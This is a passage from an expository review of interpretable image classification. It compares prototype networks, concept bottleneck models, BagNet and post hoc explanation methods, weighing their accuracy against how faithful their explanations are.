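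Training first pulls the image patches of each species towards that species' prototypes and pushes them away from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a person can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, shrinking those that link a species to another species' prototypes. This makes the model rely less on poor explanations such as "it is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

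Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and compared each version with the ordinary one, using bird photographs cropped to the bird:

| Network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes raised the accuracy of the two older networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best published results on cropped pictures. But this compares three networks with one, and a reader of the combined model has far more prototypes to check than the 2,000 in a single ProtoPNet (ten for each of 200 species). A combined model reached 80.8% on uncropped photographs, further behind the best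 rival in the paper, which reached 86.5%.

A person can follow all the arithmetic that turns similarities into a species prediction, but not how the convolutional layers produce those similarities. Someone shown two patches that "look alike" therefore has to guess in what respect. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tried to explain each match by measuring how much colour, shape and texture contributed to it.

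Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues responded to the ProtoPNet paper in 2021 with *This Looks Like That... Does it?* When they altered photographs in ways that people could hardly see, ProtoPNet treated patches that looked nothing alike as similar. The 2022 study *HIVE* tested ProtoPNet and a related model, and found that participants' judgments of which patches were alike often differed from the models'. A prototype can therefore mislead people just as a fluent written explanation can, even though the model uses it to compute its prediction.

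### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used named concepts instead of example patches. Their model has two parts:

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g predicts a list of concepts from the image x, and f predicts the label ŷ from those concepts alone. The idea was older. Koh and colleagues cite face and animal classifiers from 2009 that worked this way, and explain that end-to-end networks soon overtook them, which encouraged the belief that concepts cost accuracy.

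They tested it on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays by way of ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify the 200 bird species by way of 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training fits f to the true concepts, although it receives predicted ones in use.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to its predictions.
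- Joint training fits both at once and minimises L(label) + λ Σ L(concept), where λ sets how much the concepts count.

They compared these with an ordinary network and with one that had concepts as an extra training task but no bottleneck. For x-rays the error is in grades, on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Model | X-ray error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
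| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

Koh and colleagues conclude that bottleneck models are competitive. On x-rays they are, and they matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On birds, every bottleneck model was less accurate. The fairest comparison for birds is with the network in the last row, which learned from the same concept labels. The labels improved accuracy, as people's reasons had for the driving dataset BDD-OIA, but forcing the decision through the concepts lowered it by at least 3.7 points.

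The x-ray task suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade. For most images, there is no agreed list of concepts.

Bottlenecks also reduced errors when a misleading clue changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, then swapped the backgrounds in the test pictures. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test pictures and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Each concept occurs in many species, so it had appeared against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues note that bottlenecks might not have this advantage with other concepts or other changes.

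### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck lets the user do what the eye doctor had wanted. Suppose the second part of an x-ray model is the formula

grade = 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.6 × joint-space narrowing

and the first part predicts 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing. The formula gives 1.6, which rounds to grade 2. A radiologist looks at the x-ray and sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image. She changes the first value to 0, the formula now gives 0.6, and the grade drops to 1. She has also learned that the spur was the reason for the higher grade.

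Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups of attributes. These gains are an upper estimate of what a person would achieve, because the simulated expert never made a mistake about a bird's attributes.

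Some results do not fit well with the idea that a readable model is easy to steer. In most of the x-ray experiments, f was a small three-layer network. Corrections helped less when the researchers replaced it with a linear formula like the one above, which is easier to read, and they could not explain why. The independent bottleneck was the most accurate model once all ten concepts had been corrected, but slightly less accurate than the others without corrections.

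### Concepts that carry other information

When Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in one x-ray model, its predictions got worse. They had trained the model jointly on concepts and labels, with much more weight on the labels (a low λ), and its concept values did not match their names well.

Concept values can also carry hidden information even when they look correct. Suppose the unit for "black wing" outputs 0.90 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. Both values correctly indicate a black wing, but the second part of the model can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage, though it differs from the leakage of answers through written explanations. A reader would think the model relied on the wing being black, when it actually relied on whatever made the value slightly higher.

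Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a model to tell odd from even digits using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on pictures that contained neither digit. The correct concept values were the same for every picture, so the model should have done no better than chance, but it did considerably better.

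*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that ordinary bottleneck training requires that one can predict the concept from its unit, but allows the unit to contain other information. The paper's "minimal" version also requires that one can predict the unit's value from the concept. A unit that outputs both 0.90 and 0.94 for black wings would fail this test, because "black wing" does not determine which value it takes.

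Independent training keeps f from learning to use leaked information, because f is given only true concepts during training. The joint model's lead on birds, with 19.9% errors against the independent model's 24.0%, may therefore come partly from information outside its named concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) cites a position paper in favour of leakage. The obvious argument for tolerating it is that no list of concepts is complete, so a model restricted to the list has to ignore useful evidence. But a developer who accepts that argument should stop presenting the concepts as the whole reason for the model's predictions.

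### The chart and its critics

ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks were directly relevant to a chart that DARPA had used to justify its explainable AI programme. The chart shows neural networks as high in learning performance but low in explainability, decision trees as the reverse, and other techniques in between. Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between the two, but they call the chart notional, meaning that it illustrates an idea and doesn't plot measurements. DARPA did not regard the tension as fixed, since the programme aimed to find techniques that scored well on both.

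Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) undermines the horizontal axis. Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word and meant different things by it. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation. Transparency could mean that a person can work through the whole model, that each part has a meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood.

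By these standards a linear formula isn't automatically more interpretable than a deep network. If it has thousands of inputs, nobody can work through it, and if the inputs are obscure calculations, its weights mean little. ProtoPNet's final sum is easy to follow, but its 2,000 prototypes are too many to keep in mind and its features are as opaque as any network's, so it has no single position on DARPA's horizontal axis.

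In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin called it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records. DARPA's chart of this trade-off had no data behind it, and she thought it unfair to compare, say, a decision-tree program from the 1980s with a recent neural network. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret.

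She argues that a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, in which case at least one of them is likely to be simple. People can also see what is wrong with a readable model and improve the data or the features, so readability may eventually raise accuracy.

Craven and Shavlik's 1995 results support part of this. On the heart disease data, an ordinary decision tree was less accurate than the neural network, but TREPAN's small tree made up most of the difference. Most of the ordinary tree's loss in accuracy therefore came from how the program searched for a tree, not from a limit on what small trees can do.

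Rudin made a separate argument against post hoc explanation. She argued that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, making the original model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate agrees with a model in 90% of cases, a defendant cannot know whether his case is among the other 10%. She concluded that for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, developers should use models that are interpretable by design.

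This argument is convincing about surrogates, where the conflict between fidelity and accuracy is well known, but it is weaker against explanations that answer a narrower question. For example, if removing the source tag from a horse photograph changes a classifier's output, the classifier relied on the tag. That finding is correct even though it leaves most of the classifier unexplained.

### Does the argument hold for images?

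Rudin limited her claim about accuracy mainly to data whose features already have meaning. Individual pixels have none, so an image network has to learn its features, which makes it opaque. She offered ProtoPNet as evidence that image models could be interpretable too. Other results from the period were mixed. Module networks matched or beat opaque models on simple generated scenes but fell behind them on photographs, and most classifiers lost two or three points of accuracy when rebuilt to produce class activation maps.

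A stricter test came from Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). Their network, BagNet, is a modified ResNet-50 that processes each small patch of a photograph separately, gives it a score for every class and averages the scores:

class score = (1/n) Σ (score of patch i)

where n is the number of patches. The network ignores how the patches are arranged. Its heat map is therefore an exact account of the final score, and each value depends only on the pixels in one patch. In a class activation map, by contrast, each value can depend on a large part of the picture.

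With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet had a top-5 error of 12.4% on ImageNet, compared with 11.4% for the VGGnet that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had used and about 7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet. The maps also showed that BagNet recognised a tench, a freshwater fish, partly by fingers against a green background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

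BagNet supports Rudin's argument in that a large restriction reduced accuracy less than most people would have expected. It also shows the limits of her argument for images. BagNet was still about five points less accurate than the best comparable network, and it explains its decisions only down to the level of patches. A deep network computes each patch's score, so a reader knows exactly how much the fingers contributed but not how the network recognises fingers.

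Later work narrowed the accuracy gap but did not remove this difficulty. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the need for concept labels as a main limitation of bottlenecks, and explains how CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, can represent concept words instead. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues used a language model to propose the concepts and CLIP to score them. Their bottleneck reached about 72% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with about 76% for the ordinary network it was built from.

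Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei Weng found in 2024 that a bottleneck of random, meaningless "concepts" can be nearly as accurate as a real one if it has enough of them. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model decides by the concepts it lists. They proposed comparing models that use only about five concepts for each decision, which is also closer to what a person can read. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses the same doubt about bottlenecks added to already trained networks.

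*B-cosification* (2024), by Shreyash Arya and colleagues, converts existing networks so that the whole calculation for any one image reduces to a single weighted sum over its pixels. The converted networks stay close to ordinary ones in accuracy. Their explanations are faithful by construction, but they again show only which pixels are important, without naming any concepts.

For images, Rudin's claim holds better than DARPA's chart would suggest, but only for a modest kind of interpretability. Developers can make the last step of an image classifier readable while losing between zero and about five points of accuracy. Nobody in these studies also made the learned features readable, which is where a network would confuse a bus with a bus shelter.

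### The case for post hoc methods

Kim and colleagues argued for explaining finished networks because a user who already has an accurate model may find it costly to replace. A replacement would also not help an accident investigator, who has to explain the network that was driving at the time.

Post hoc methods can also reveal features that nobody thought to look for. A list of concepts for a horse classifier would probably include legs and manes, but not a line of small print in the corner of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't need a list of concepts, so it was able to reveal that line.

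Supporters of bottlenecks reasonably reply that post hoc concepts are often inaccurate. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read concepts from an ordinary network's activity, much as TCAV does, the average error on bird attributes was 9%, compared with 3% for a bottleneck. Even if the classifiers were accurate, a user still would not know from them how to change a single concept inside the network and see the effect.

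Models that are interpretable by design also need outside checks. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues applied post hoc heat maps to concept bottleneck models. The maps suggested that the units named after concepts often did not respond to the matching parts of the image. A user who read only the names would not have noticed this.
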